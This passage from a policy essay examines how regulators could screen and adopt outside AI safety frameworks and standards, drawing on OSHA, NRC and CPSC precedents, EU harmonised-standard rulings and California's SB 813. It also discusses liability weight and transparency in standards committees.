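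The main obstacle to the fuller study is access. Simcoe could study the Internet Engineering Task Force because it publishes its drafts and mailing lists, which JTC 21 does not. In a letter of 30 April 2026, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, the European Ombudsman noted the complaint that the public still could not see the committee's composition, agendas or minutes, and asked for a meeting about whether the Commission could require more openness. Researchers could work under a confidentiality agreement and publish only totals, so a study need not wait for that dispute to end. They would still need the consent of CEN and CENELEC, and the consultants would have to disclose their clients, at least to the researchers.

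## Whether a regulator can judge a framework it did not write

Company influence over a standard matters less if the regulator can recognise a weak clause and refuse it. The California Chamber of Commerce doubted that seven commissioners could do this across every field that uses AI. But judging a standard takes less work than writing one, and American regulators have judged outside standards for more than fifty years, with mixed results.

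A California commission set up in 2026 would have had at least these documents to consider:

| Document | Author | Edition | Free to read? | Outcomes or procedures? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Risk Management Framework | NIST | Version 1.0, January 2023, with a supplement on generative AI from July 2024 | Yes | Procedures, many of which NIST calls outcomes |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | ISO and IEC's committee on AI | First edition, December 2023 | No | Procedures |
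| Safety and security chapter of the EU code of practice | Independent experts appointed by the EU's AI Office | July 2025 | Yes | Mostly procedures, with limits that each developer sets for itself |
| Responsible Scaling Policy | Anthropic | Version 3, from February 2026 | Yes | Capability thresholds and regular risk reports |
| Preparedness Framework | OpenAI | Version 2, April 2025 | Yes | Capability thresholds, which OpenAI judges itself |

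Neither NIST's framework nor the EU code sets a limit against which an auditor could measure risk. A typical "outcome" in NIST's framework is that an organisation understands and documents its legal obligations, and NIST says the framework does not prescribe how much risk to tolerate. Under the EU code, each developer defines its own risk tiers and explains why it finds the remaining risk acceptable.

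Commitment 8 of the code's safety chapter, a good example of a procedure, requires a developer to assign four responsibilities for systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The developer must also give the people who hold them enough staff, money, information and computing power, and promote a healthy risk culture. An inspector can quickly check whether someone holds each role, but would struggle to measure the culture. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets the commitment, partly by comparing it with practice in other safety-critical industries, and provides a detailed checklist for assigning the four roles. A public body can therefore make someone else's text easier to check without rewriting it, although this checklist came out fifteen months after the code.

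ISO/IEC 42001 is the only document in the table that costs money. SB 813 would have required the commission to publish its standards on a public website, but the commission could not have posted ISO's text without permission.

### OSHA adopts everything at once

The 1970 law that created OSHA gave the agency two years to turn existing consensus standards into binding rules without the usual public comment. OSHA did most of this in May 1971, a month after the law took effect, and adopted the ACGIH chemical limits in the same batch.

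Committees had written many of these standards as voluntary advice for companies. Once the standards became law, inspectors had to enforce the shape of toilet seats and the exact height for hanging a fire extinguisher. Employers ridiculed the rules, and in October 1978 OSHA revoked 928 provisions that it considered unnecessary for safety.

OSHA also turned a recommendation in one consensus standard into a requirement. The standard said that scaffolds *should* have a ladder or other safe access, and OSHA's version said that they *shall*. In 1977 a federal appeals court refused to enforce OSHA's version because the agency had made the change without the public procedure required for a new rule. An AI commission would face the same problem with NIST's framework, which is all voluntary advice. If the commission made any of it compulsory, it would be writing a new standard and would have to justify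 it as one.

In OSHA's defence, most American workplaces had few binding federal safety rules before 1971, and workers got protection from unguarded machines years sooner than if the agency had written every rule itself. Congress's bigger mistake was to make adoption quick but leave revision slow. OSHA based its rule on flammable liquids on a 1969 fire code, and much of that text is still in force, although the code itself has changed many times since. Congress could have avoided this by making every provision adopted this way expire after a few years unless OSHA had reviewed it.

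### The nuclear regulator's conditions

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has more control over the standards it adopts. The American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) publishes a code for boilers and pressure vessels, and the NRC's rules make particular editions binding on nuclear plants. They also set a long list of conditions, which might exclude a paragraph of the code, limit when a plant can use a method or require an extra inspection.

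ASME publishes a new edition of its code every two years. NRC staff review the changes, propose which to accept, and take public comments before the new edition becomes binding. Between editions, ASME also approves alternative methods called code cases. The NRC allows plants to use some of these, allows others with conditions, and has not approved the rest. A plant can also propose its own alternative if it can show that the method is safe enough.

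In March 2002, workers at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio found a hole about the size of a football in the steel lid of the reactor vessel. Boric acid had leaked through a cracked nozzle and eaten through the steel until only a thin inner lining held back the pressure. The inspections the ASME code then required were poor at finding such cracks early. The NRC ordered plants to inspect more thoroughly in 2003, ASME wrote a new inspection method, and in 2008 the NRC required that method, with conditions of its own.

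This is a good model for adopting a standard, but the NRC's expertise did not prevent the problem at Davis-Besse. The NRC already suspected that nozzles were cracking, yet in late 2001 it let the plant's owner put off an inspection for several weeks.

The NRC also has advantages an AI commission would lack. It employs many engineers, some of whom sit on ASME's committees, and has decades of inspection records. Steel behaves much the same from year to year, while a new AI model may have abilities that no existing test covers.

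### The test for consumer products

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) must judge a voluntary standard before replacing it. Under a 1981 law, the CPSC must rely on the voluntary standard if following it would adequately reduce the risk of injury and companies are likely to comply substantially.

A made-up example shows why the law asks about both. Suppose a product injures 1,000 people a year.

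| Standard | Injuries it prevents when a product complies | Share of products that comply | Injuries prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict, half followed | 80% | 50% | 400 |
| Strict, widely followed | 80% | 95% | 760 |
| Weak, widely followed | 40% | 95% | 380 |

A weak standard that nearly everyone follows can prevent about as many injuries as a strict one that half the industry ignores. For frontier AI, a commission would need to decide how to measure compliance. If five of six developers follow a framework, compliance looks high, but the sixth may have the most capable model.

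To issue its own rule, the CPSC must show that the voluntary standard fails one of the two conditions, that the rule's benefits bear a reasonable relationship to its costs, and that no less burdensome rule would be enough. In 2023 a federal appeals court struck down the CPSC's rule on custom window blinds, whose cords can strangle children, partly because the agency had not let the public see the incident reports it had relied on.

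Congress reversed the burden for cots, prams and other durable infant products in 2008. The CPSC must now issue mandatory rules that are at least substantially the same as the voluntary standard, and stricter if that would reduce the risk further. When the standards body revises its text, the new version becomes law after 180 days unless the CPSC objects that it does not improve safety. This keeps the rules up to date much better than OSHA's approach did, but the CPSC needs staff who can review a revision within 90 days.

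A regulator can apply a demanding test to an outside standard and still miss an unsafe limit in it. In April 2017 the Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) proposed to adopt a voluntary standard that let the backs of inclined baby sleepers slope by up to 30 degrees. Two years later, Fisher-Price recalled about 4.7 million of its sleepers after more than 30 babies died in them. The CPSC then hired a biomechanics researcher, who found that the inclined designs she tested were unsafe and that a slope of 10 degrees or less was likely to be safe. The CPSC's final rule, in June 2021, set the limit at 10 degrees.

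Anyone with a protractor could have checked the 30-degree limit, so the standard would have passed a test of clarity. The CPSC learned the limit was wrong only after babies died and it paid for an experiment. A regulator worried about AI-assisted biological weapons cannot wait for deaths, so it would need an experiment first.

### The European Commission's review of draft AI standards

The European Commission has come closest to doing this kind of screening for AI, in its February 2025 review of the draft harmonised standards. According to the European Commission's reply to the Ombudsman, the dozen or so officials, from its digital department and its research centre, used a checklist that CEN and CENELEC had agreed with the Commission for outside consultants who assess standards in other fields. Its criteria include these:

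- The standard should be consistent with EU legislation, and should not interpret legal requirements or repeat them unsuitably.
- Its wording should leave no room for arbitrary choices.
- Its tests should be reproducible, and suitable for showing objectively that a product meets the legal requirements.
- Its requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company.

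The officials criticised the drafts' structure and scope, as well as their technical detail and how the standards fitted together. The Commission took the review as confirmation of its expertise, but a careful reader could find all of these problems without testing an AI system. The review does not show whether the same officials would have noticed an accuracy threshold that was clear and reproducible but too low.

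The checklist was also designed for products, so it fits AI regulation imperfectly. Article 17 of the AI Act requires a provider to have a quality management system. Because this is a requirement on the company, a standard for it cannot fully meet the last criterion. The EU code's rule about giving risk managers enough resources would fail the same criterion. An AI commission could use most of the list, but it would need different criteria for rules about how a company is run.

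The Commission was also checking the drafts against its 2023 request, which predated the final Act. Its *Commission Implementing Decision of 23.6.2025 on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request four months after the review. A commission that screens a document before its legal requirements are settled may have to repeat part of the work.

Officials take part while standards are being drafted, as well as reviewing them at the end. Seven are registered as observers on JTC 21, including five from the unit that supervises the AI Act. In other fields, the Commission used to rely on outside consultants, and standards often turned out to be unfit for citation when they were submitted. Attending meetings lets officials catch such problems earlier. But some of the officials who advise on a draft will later help decide whether it is good enough, and they may be reluctant to reject a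 text they have spent two years helping to fix.

The EU can also correct a mistake after adoption. The European Parliament or a member state can formally object to a harmonised standard that the Official Journal already cites, and the Commission can then keep, restrict or withdraw the citation.

### Why ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit

The Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001 as a way to satisfy Article 17 because of "foundational differences" in how the two texts define risk and in the purpose of their management systems.

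ISO's management standards define risk as the effect of uncertainty, which can be good or bad for the organisation. The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability and severity of harm. Suppose a company sells a recruitment tool that wrongly rejects 200 suitable applicants a year, and fixing it would cost €300,000. If the company expects complaints and lawsuits to cost only €50,000, it could decide under its own risk criteria that the fix is not worthwhile. Under the Act, the risk is the harm to the 200 applicants, and the money the company saves by not fixing the tool does not offset it.

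ISO/IEC 42001 requires an organisation to assess how its AI systems affect individuals and society, but the organisation sets its own criteria for which of those effects to accept.

There are also gaps in its coverage. BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared Article 17 with ISO/IEC 42001 and with ISO 9001, the general standard on quality management, in slides for a July webinar:

| What Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 | ISO/IEC 42001 |
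|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act, including conformity assessment | Nothing | Nothing |
| Design, verification and validation of each AI system | Generic requirements for making products | Requirements for processes, with optional controls |
| Data management | Nothing | Optional controls |
| Monitoring a system after sale | Nothing | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
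| Reporting serious incidents | Nothing | Nothing |
| Communicating with authorities | Nothing | Nothing |

ISO/IEC 42001 does not cover three of the six subjects. For two others, a company can choose which controls to apply, so an auditor could certify a company that had left out a control the Act effectively requires. BSI sells standards, so it has a reason to emphasise the need for a new one, but anyone with copies of the documents can check its comparison.

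The work that went into ISO/IEC 42001 remained useful after the rejection. The law firm CMS notes that the draft of EN 18286, the European replacement, included annexes mapping its requirements to both ISO standards, so that most organisations can adapt their existing systems. That approach suits a regulator that finds a document useful but incomplete.

### A screening procedure

These cases suggest six steps a commission could use to judge an outside document. The first is to record the exact edition, because the author may change the text during the review.

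1. **Map the document to the legal duty.** For each requirement in the law, staff note which clause is supposed to satisfy it and whether the two use key words in the same sense. This is how the Commission found the problem with "risk" in ISO/IEC 42001.
2. **Find the gaps.** Staff list the legal requirements that no clause covers, the clauses that a company may skip, and the recommendations that use "should". They also list clauses that serve no legal purpose, so that the commission does not end up enforcing the AI equivalent of toilet seat rules.
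3. **Check that the tests are reproducible.** Two auditors who do not talk to each other apply the clause to the same system. If one passes it and the other fails it, the clause needs more detail.
4. **Trace who wrote each clause.** Staff ask who proposed the wording, who paid that person and what evidence they gave. The chemical limits show why this matters, since unpublished company data were the only justification for some of them.
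5. **Adopt, adopt with conditions or reject.** The commission publishes its reasons, and lists its conditions next to the clauses they change, as the NRC does.
6. **Set a review date.** The adopted text lapses on that date unless the commission renews it. New evidence, such as a serious incident, triggers an earlier review.

The first two steps mostly involve careful reading, so a few lawyers and engineers could do them. A commission can therefore screen many documents and drop the worst ones early.

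The fourth step will often fail. The platform JTC 21 uses shows no affiliation for an expert except the national standards body that appointed them. A commission could still treat missing information as a reason to examine a clause more closely, especially if the clause is lenient and would save companies a lot of money.

Checking reproducibility is much harder, because auditors need access to the models. SB 813 gave its commission no power to demand that access, although a developer could have volunteered for a pilot programme. In a 2024 statement quoted in the Assembly privacy committee's July analysis, Anthropic argued that working out which standards to test AI systems against would require prototypes and evidence from using them. That is a good reason to run pilots, but the companies that volunteer may not be the ones whose models most need testing.

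The hardest question is whether a threshold is strict enough, and the six steps do not fully answer it. Two auditors may agree that a baby sleeper slopes by 30 degrees, but their agreement does not show that 30 degrees is safe. For the few thresholds that matter most, the commission would need to pay for its own research, as the CPSC did, and accept that the answer may still be uncertain.

### A worked illustration

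The example below applies the six steps to one clause of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. No commission has carried out this review. The clause is from version 2, published in April 2025, and a real commission would first have to check whether OpenAI had replaced it.

Under the clause, a model reaches "High" capability in biology and chemistry if it gives people with only a basic technical background meaningful extra help that enables them to create known biological or chemical threats. That help is measured against the tools available in 2021. OpenAI commits to having sufficient safeguards in place before it releases such a model.

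California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish how they decide whether a model could pose a catastrophic risk, but it lets them choose the threshold. The commission could therefore accept OpenAI's threshold as it is for a minimum standard, but for an advanced standard it would have to compare that threshold with the harms SB 53 is meant to prevent.

| | SB 53's "catastrophic risk" | OpenAI's "severe harm" |
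|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 50 | Thousands |
| Financial damage | More than $1 billion | Hundreds of billions of dollars |
| Weapons | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Biological and chemical, with nuclear and radiological risks in a category for further research |

An attack that killed 500 people would count as a catastrophe under the law but would fall below OpenAI's definition.

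The clause covers models that help novices, and a separate, higher threshold covers models that help experts create new kinds of threat. Neither clearly covers a model that helps a trained biologist make a known pathogen much faster, although SB 53 refers to "expert-level assistance" regardless of who receives it. The clause also leaves out radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI might address some of these points in another document, as Anthropic did when it published a separate framework for complying with SB 53, so the commission should ask OpenAI before treating them as omissions.

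**Reproducibility.** The clause doesn't specify how much help is "meaningful" or how to measure it. In one possible test, novices would attempt harmless laboratory tasks that require similar skills, with or without the model. For example, 10% might succeed with 2021 tools and 25% with the model.

| Novices in each group | Successes without the model | Successes with the model | Plausible range for the model's effect (95% interval) |
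|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4 | 10 | 1 point worse to 31 points better |
| 200 | 20 | 50 | 8 to 22 points better |

A developer using the smaller trial could report finding no statistically significant effect, while the larger trial would show a clear effect from the same model. The commission would therefore have to specify the trial size and the increase that counts as meaningful. If it set that increase at 5 points, the model in the larger trial would clearly exceed the limit.

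The fixed 2021 baseline is a strength because a company cannot make a model look harmless by comparing it with the previous one. If five models in a row each raised the success rate by 3 points, the rate would rise from 10% to 25%, but no model would look like a big change from its predecessor.

OpenAI wrote the clause and benefits if it is lenient, but this does not show that the clause is weak, and the fixed baseline works against the company's interest. The commission could ask OpenAI which outside experts it consulted, what alternatives it considered and why it chose novices. It could also ask researchers without ties to any developer to propose their own threshold, then compare it with OpenAI's.

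**Decision.** The commission could adopt the clause for its advanced standard on these conditions:

- "Severe harm" takes SB 53's figures of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.
- The clause covers people with professional training as well as novices, and radiological and nuclear weapons as well as biological and chemical ones.
- An independent evaluator runs the trial, with at least 200 people in each group, and treats an increase of 5 points or more as meaningful.
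- The 2021 baseline stays.

OpenAI could reasonably object that a 400-person trial would take months and delay releases. The commission might then let a developer skip the trial if the developer assumes its model has crossed the threshold and applies the safeguards. That would save time and remove the incentive to argue about statistics, but the commission would have to judge the safeguards.

The commission could review the standard after twelve months, or sooner if a trial or an incident showed that the 5-point limit was wrong. If OpenAI published a new version in the meantime, the standard would keep the adopted text until the commission had screened the new clause.

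## How much legal weight an adopted standard should carry, and who may see how it was made

Getting a clause right matters more if following the adopted standard also protects companies from lawsuits, because the more protection they get, the more they gain from loose wording.

Suppose a developer expects to pay $50 million in damages over the life of a model. A strict safety standard would cost $30 million to follow, and a lax one $5 million. In the first three rows of the table the standard is voluntary, so the developer follows it only if that would save more in damages than it costs.

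| Legal weight of the standard | Damages saved by following it | Gain if the text is strict | Gain if the text is lax | What a lax text is worth to the developer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A court may consider it | $5m | $0 (ignores it) | $0 (breaks even) | $0 |
| A strong presumption that the developer took care | $20m | $0 (ignores it) | $15m | $15m |
| A complete defence | $40m | $10m | $35m | $25m |
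| Compulsory, with no protection | $0 | −$30m | −$5m | $25m |

The developer will follow the strict standard only if it gets the complete defence. But that defence also makes a lax standard worth $25 million more to the developer than a strict one, which gives it a strong reason to lobby for a lax one. A more generous defence would not raise that figure, which is the difference in cost between the two standards. A compulsory standard gives the developer the same reason to lobby, but injured people keep their full right to sue.

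The example leaves out the accidents that a strict standard would prevent, and counting them would narrow the gap. It also shows only that companies have an incentive, and California's experience is mixed evidence that they act on it. The first AI version of SB 813 offered the most protection, yet the California Chamber of Commerce and TechNet opposed it, objecting, among other things, that it kept industry out of the private bodies that would write the standards. That fits the theory, because protection is worth less to a company that has no say in what it must do to get it. But the same groups opposed the 2026 version, which offered very little protection and reserved two seats for business.

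### How SB 813's protection shrank

As drafted in March 2025, the bill would have made certification an affirmative defence. A defendant who proved that a system was certified when it injured someone would win, even if the injured person proved carelessness, unless there was intentional misconduct. Staff of the California Senate Judiciary Committee pointed out that the defence covered anyone who used a certified system, as well as its developer. In their example, a company buys certified self-driving software, notices serious safety problems and puts cars that use it on the road anyway. If one of the cars then killed a pedestrian, the family could not hold either the company or the developer liable.

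At the April hearing McNerney agreed to replace the defence with a rebuttable presumption. A court would presume that the developer of a certified system had taken due care unless someone introduced admissible evidence to the contrary. Companies that only used the system lost their protection.

This was a bigger change than it sounds, because a presumption that the defendant was careful adds little in a negligence case, where the injured person already has to prove carelessness. One credible expert witness could probably have overcome it. The presumption would also have been little help against a product liability claim, where a maker can be liable for a defective product however careful it was. It would have mattered most in settlement talks and when the claimant could not get evidence from inside the developer.

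McNerney dropped the presumption in January 2026. In July, he added the much weaker rule that an audit under one of the commission's standards was "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a lawsuit over harm.

The enacted law keeps that rule with one change that could matter. The July version covered audits under a standard the commission had *published*. The final text, which CalMatters reproduces, covers audits under a standard *identified* under the law, because the Government Operations Agency will no longer write standards. It must instead identify and consider existing documents, including those of AI companies, and the law does not define "standard". A developer could therefore argue that an audit against its own framework qualifies. A court might respond that a framework is not a standard, or that considering a document is different from approving it.

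The rule applies to the fact that an audit took place, whatever its result, so an injured person could presumably also use a bad audit against the company. But audits are voluntary, and a company that expects a bad result can skip the audit to avoid creating the evidence.

AB 1405 affects lawsuits less directly. From 2029 only registered auditors may conduct covered audits, so a judge or jury will at least know the auditor had to meet the state's independence rules.

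### The case for a strong reward

The academics and civil society experts who supported the 2025 bill argued that it would give AI companies an incentive to meet state-of-the-art requirements, and that legal clarity would help the public trust AI. A voluntary scheme needs to offer some reward for taking part. Letting courts consider an audit is a weak reward, since they could already do that.

Since 2018, Ohio has given businesses an affirmative defence against tort claims over data breaches if their security programmes reasonably conform to a recognised framework, such as those of NIST or ISO. The case for such a strong reward is better in cybersecurity than in AI, because companies and auditors had used those frameworks for years before Ohio gave them legal weight.

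The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, made the best objection to an affirmative defence. A company that followed a good standard can already tell the court so, and will often win. If the standard is inadequate, the defence takes away the claims of the people the standard failed to protect. The extra protection therefore makes the most difference when the standard is bad. Courts make mistakes too, and even a careful company may pay a lot to defend itself, but these are better arguments for a modest presumption than for a complete defence.

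A coalition of the California Initiative for Technology & Democracy, the Children's Advocacy Institute and Tech Equity worried about recklessness, and gave the example of a certified armed drone that accidentally shoots down an airliner. In this example, the developer would escape liability even if the Attorney General was already removing the certifier's designation. The coalition thought the state should simply regulate AI developers, as it regulates other products that can do great harm.

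The Senate committee's staff added that a certified developer would have little economic reason to keep looking for new risks. A company using the system would even have a reason not to look, because knowing about a danger might make its carelessness count as intentional misconduct.

Lawmakers can also give a standard partial weight. Under a 2021 Connecticut law, a business that follows a recognised cybersecurity framework can avoid punitive damages but still has to compensate the people it harmed. For AI, a legislature could make protection depend on how the standard was written. Any published standard could count as evidence, but only one written through an open procedure, with votes from outside the industry, could create a presumption in a company's favour. Companies that wanted the stronger protection would then have a reason to support open procedures.

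### One edition, or whatever comes next

A law that relies on an outside document can name one edition, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023 (static incorporation), or refer to the latest edition (dynamic incorporation).

Dynamic incorporation keeps the law up to date, but it lets whoever writes the document change the law without any official agreeing. Suppose a state gave companies legal protection for following the latest version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. OpenAI could then immediately reduce what it had to do for that protection by raising the threshold for a dangerous model. A change to a consensus standard would at least need a committee's approval, but the committee would still be private.

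US federal agencies cannot write regulations that automatically adopt later versions of a standard, because the Office of the Federal Register approves only a specific edition. California's rules for state agencies also normally require a dated edition, unless a statute says that later amendments apply. The EU's Official Journal cites dated editions too, and the law firm Arthur Cox lists the first one cited for the AI Act as EN 18286:2026.

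Legislatures allow themselves more freedom. Texas's 2025 AI law can protect a company that finds its own violation through an internal review, provided the company otherwise substantially complies with the most recent version of NIST's generative AI profile or with another recognised framework. NIST is a public body, but many of the other recognised frameworks come from private organisations.

American courts have sometimes struck down laws that let private parties set binding rules. In 1936 the US Supreme Court rejected a law that let the larger coal producers set wages and hours for their competitors, partly because the producers' interests might conflict with those of the companies they bound. California's courts are more permissive. In *Kugler v. Yocum* (1968) the state's Supreme Court upheld a city ordinance that tied firefighters' pay to the average in Los Angeles, partly because Los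 Angeles had to pay those wages itself and so had a motive to keep them reasonable. An AI standards body would lack that safeguard if many of its members worked for companies that would benefit from a lax standard.

Static incorporation can leave an old edition of a standard in force for decades, as OSHA's flammable liquids rule shows. The 2008 law on infant products is a compromise, under which a revised standard takes effect unless the Consumer Product Safety Commission objects in time. This works if the regulator has enough staff to read every revision. Otherwise, revisions can take effect without review, and the private body is in effect writing the law.

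For AI frameworks that developers write themselves, the opposite default seems safer. The old edition would stay in force until officials approve the new one, with a deadline for their decision. In the meantime, a company could follow the new edition wherever it is stricter.

### The Chamber's question about rulemaking

The Assembly privacy committee's July analysis quotes the California Chamber of Commerce's reasons for its complaint about the Administrative Procedure Act. The Chamber wanted to know whether the commission's standards would be advisory guidance, benchmarks that companies had to follow in practice, or conditions for complying with other laws.

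The concern has a basis in California law. The Act covers any general rule that an agency adopts to implement or interpret the law it administers, whatever the agency calls it. A rule that skipped the Act's procedure is known in California as an "underground regulation", and courts can refuse to enforce it. SB 813's minimum standards looked much like interpretations of state laws, since they would have explained how an auditor checks compliance with them. The commission could have replied that it did not administer those laws and that its standards were not binding. The advanced standards, which went beyond the law, would have been easier to defend as advice.

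The procedure takes time because an agency must allow at least 45 days for comments and respond to each objection, and then a separate office checks that the rule is clear, necessary and consistent with other law. Its effect on capture is mixed. The comments are public, so anyone can see what each company asked for and what changed afterwards. But Wagner found information capture in this kind of procedure, because the best-funded participants can submit the most.

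The final law does not exempt the Government Operations Agency from the Act. The agency's criteria for designating verifiers would apply to every applicant, so they seem to need the full procedure. Under Newsom's executive order, the agency has four months between the law taking effect and the deadline for the criteria. That is enough for a fast rulemaking, but it leaves the working groups little time to influence the draft, and companies that arrive with prepared text will have an advantage.

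### When a private text becomes part of the law

Two rulings by the EU's highest court help explain what happens to a private standard when EU law relies on it. In the first case, a builder, James Elliott Construction, used crushed rock from Irish Asphalt in a youth centre in Dublin. The rock contained pyrite, which swelled and cracked the building. The builder sued, and the Irish courts had to interpret a harmonised standard for that kind of rock.

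In *James Elliott* (2016) the Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard cited in the Official Journal because such a standard is part of EU law, even though a private body wrote it and companies could choose not to follow it. The Court relied partly on the European Commission's role in requesting, monitoring and citing these standards. The European Commission says it tightened its procedures after the ruling, and it moved the citations from the Journal's information series to its legislation series.

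The Court also limited the presumption of conformity, which helps a manufacturer sell a product across the EU but did not settle whether the rock was fit for sale under Irish contract law. A company that follows EN 18286 therefore has strong protection from regulators on quality management, but may not have the same protection when a customer sues. By contrast, the versions of SB 813 that gave a certificate or an audit any legal weight did so in lawsuits over harm, and none of them presumed that the company had complied with state law.

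The second ruling was about access to standards. Public.Resource.Org, an American non-profit that puts legal documents online, and Right to Know, an Irish non-profit, asked the Commission for four harmonised standards, three about toys and one about nickel. The Commission refused, to protect the commercial interests of the standards bodies, which sell their documents.

In March 2024 the Court of Justice ruled for the two non-profits that had requested access to harmonised standards. It held that these standards are part of EU law, so people must be able to read them to know their rights and duties, and that this public interest overrode the standards bodies' loss of sales. It did not decide whether such standards can have copyright. Because the case was about requests for access, the Court also did not order the Commission to publish every standard online. ISO and IEC later took the Commission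 to court over the release of standards that contain their text.

The Commission says this ruling covers a standard only once the Official Journal cites it. On that reading, the ruling has covered EN 18286 since October 2026. It does not yet cover the drafts on risk management, data and human oversight, although companies are already preparing to follow them.

### Copyright in American standards

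American courts have treated similar disputes as copyright questions. Peter Veeck, who ran a website in Texas, bought a private organisation's model building codes and posted them as the law of two small towns that had adopted them. In 2002 a federal appeals court ruled by 9 to 6 that the codes had no copyright protection once they were law.

The US Supreme Court has not decided whether private authors keep copyright in a text that becomes law. In 2020 it rejected Georgia's claim to copyright in the official notes to its statutes, reasoning that the notes were the work of the legislature and that lawmakers cannot own the law. The ruling does not help much when a regulator adopts an outside text, because a standards committee's members are not legislators.

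The most relevant case for AI standards began in 2013, when three standards bodies, including ASTM and the National Fire Protection Association, sued Public.Resource.Org for posting hundreds of their standards that government rules had incorporated. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that posting these standards for free was fair use, an exception to copyright. It did not decide whether the standards had lost copyright altogether. The standards bodies could not show that the postings had reduced their sales, though the website had been operating for about fifteen years.

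One probable reason is that many rules still cite old editions, while engineers need to buy the new ones. Static incorporation therefore limits the sales a standards body loses to free access. Dynamic incorporation would increase those losses, because the free legal text would always be the current edition, which is the one customers want to buy.

The EU and US cases both tie public access to legal force, which leaves a gap for voluntary schemes like California's. If an audit under a private standard can influence a lawsuit but no law requires anyone to follow the standard, it is unclear whether the American ruling would protect someone who posts the standard. An injured person might have to buy the standard that the company is using in its defence. The enacted law requires the agency to publish its own criteria but not the standards it identifies. The agency could avoid this problem by relying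 only on standards that the public can read for free, or by negotiating free access with the publisher.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

These cases were about finished standards. Corporate Europe Observatory's complaint about JTC 21 concerns the years of work before a standard is finished. It complained to the European Ombudsman in July 2025, according to the Ombudsman's case page, and asked that:

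- the Commission publish the affiliations of the experts who write harmonised standards;
- consultants declare their interests and name the clients they represent;
- committees and working groups publish their minutes and working documents;
- the Commission further improve the balance of interests.

The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry on 26 September. Her opening letter, *How the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, explains that AI standards raise the stakes because CEN and CENELEC have to make broad choices about safety and fundamental rights as well as technical ones. Anjinho also thought it hard to reconcile recent court rulings with the Commission's claim that it was not responsible for what the standards bodies produced or how they produced it.

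Under the standards bodies' rules, working documents should not leave the participating organisations. Under the code of conduct, experts should not identify a speaker or the speaker's employer outside the official minutes without consent. The Commission told the campaigners that data protection and copyright prevented wider sharing of the minutes.

In its reply of 12 February 2026, the European Commission accepted that it must monitor the work closely but rejected most of the demands. It gave three main reasons:

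1. It did not hold the documents.
2. Drafts, minutes and contributions are not part of EU law, so the 2024 ruling does not apply to them.
3. Publishing them would harm the standards bodies' commercial interests. Anyone can already comment on a draft during the public enquiry.

The first reason explains why the Commission could not answer the campaigners' request, but it is a poor reason for leaving things as they are. Several officials can log in to the committee's online platform, and under EU law the standards bodies must send the Commission any draft it asks for. The Commission also obtained documents from those bodies for the Ombudsman to inspect.

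The second reason goes beyond what the Court decided. In a letter of 30 April, the European Ombudsman pointed out that the Court had not considered whether a public interest might also justify releasing agendas, minutes and lists of participants. She also requested a meeting, which was to take place before 16 June.

The third reason is convincing for a nearly final draft, which a company might use instead of buying the standard, but much less convincing for a list of employers, because nobody buys such a list.

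On 27 November 2026 the European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the development of EU AI standards more open (*Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). By then EN 18286 already had legal effect, but the public still could not see the minutes of the group that wrote it. The Ombudsman cannot force an EU institution to act, though a refusal would be awkward for the Commission.

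### Drafts, minutes and clients

The documents differ enough that a regulator should not treat them as a package.

| What to publish | Main reason for | Main reason against | A possible compromise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts and proposed changes | Outsiders can see which change weakened a clause | A late draft may replace a paid copy | Publish each draft when the next one replaces it |
| Minutes | They show why the committee rejected an alternative | Experts may speak less freely | Publish decisions and reasons without naming speakers |
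| Members' employers | Readers can see if one company has people in several delegations | Privacy, and possible harassment of individuals | List employers for each working group without personal names |
| Consultants' clients | A consultant may be representing a developer | Client confidentiality | Name only clients who pay for the committee work |

The best argument for secrecy is that it lets people speak frankly. An engineer might admit in private that her company's safety test doesn't work, but not if a journalist could quote her. Public minutes can also push the real negotiation into phone calls and private meetings, which favours companies with colleagues in many delegations. But the Internet Engineering Task Force works in the open, and companies still send their engineers. Its subject is less politically sensitive than discrimination or policing, so the comparison is imperfect.

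These objections carry little weight against requiring consultants to disclose which client is paying for their committee seat. Consultants could keep the rest of their business private, and anyone unwilling to name the client could decline the seat. Disclosure would also make headcounts of the committee far more informative. Requiring experts to disclose their employers would be even easier, because each national body presumably knows who employs the experts it appoints.

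Drafts matter most to anyone checking whether industry members changed a text. In the public enquiry, outsiders see only one draft, after the committee has made its main choices, so they cannot see what the committee removed earlier. Standards bodies would lose few sales by releasing old drafts after a delay, because a superseded draft is no substitute for the finished standard.

A public commission would be more open by default. Federal advisory committees in the United States generally have to meet in public, keep minutes and release their working papers, with exceptions for material such as trade secrets. California's open meetings law requires much the same of state boards and commissions, and would presumably have covered SB 813's seven-member commission.

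It is less clear whether this law covers the working groups that replaced them. The Government Operations Agency is not a board, and SB 813 requires it only to report the groups' findings to the Legislature. The public may therefore learn what the engineers from competing AI companies concluded without learning who proposed it or who disagreed. The agency could fix this without a new law by publishing the groups' members, employers and drafts, starting with the first meeting, and requiring anyone who joins to disclose paying clients.
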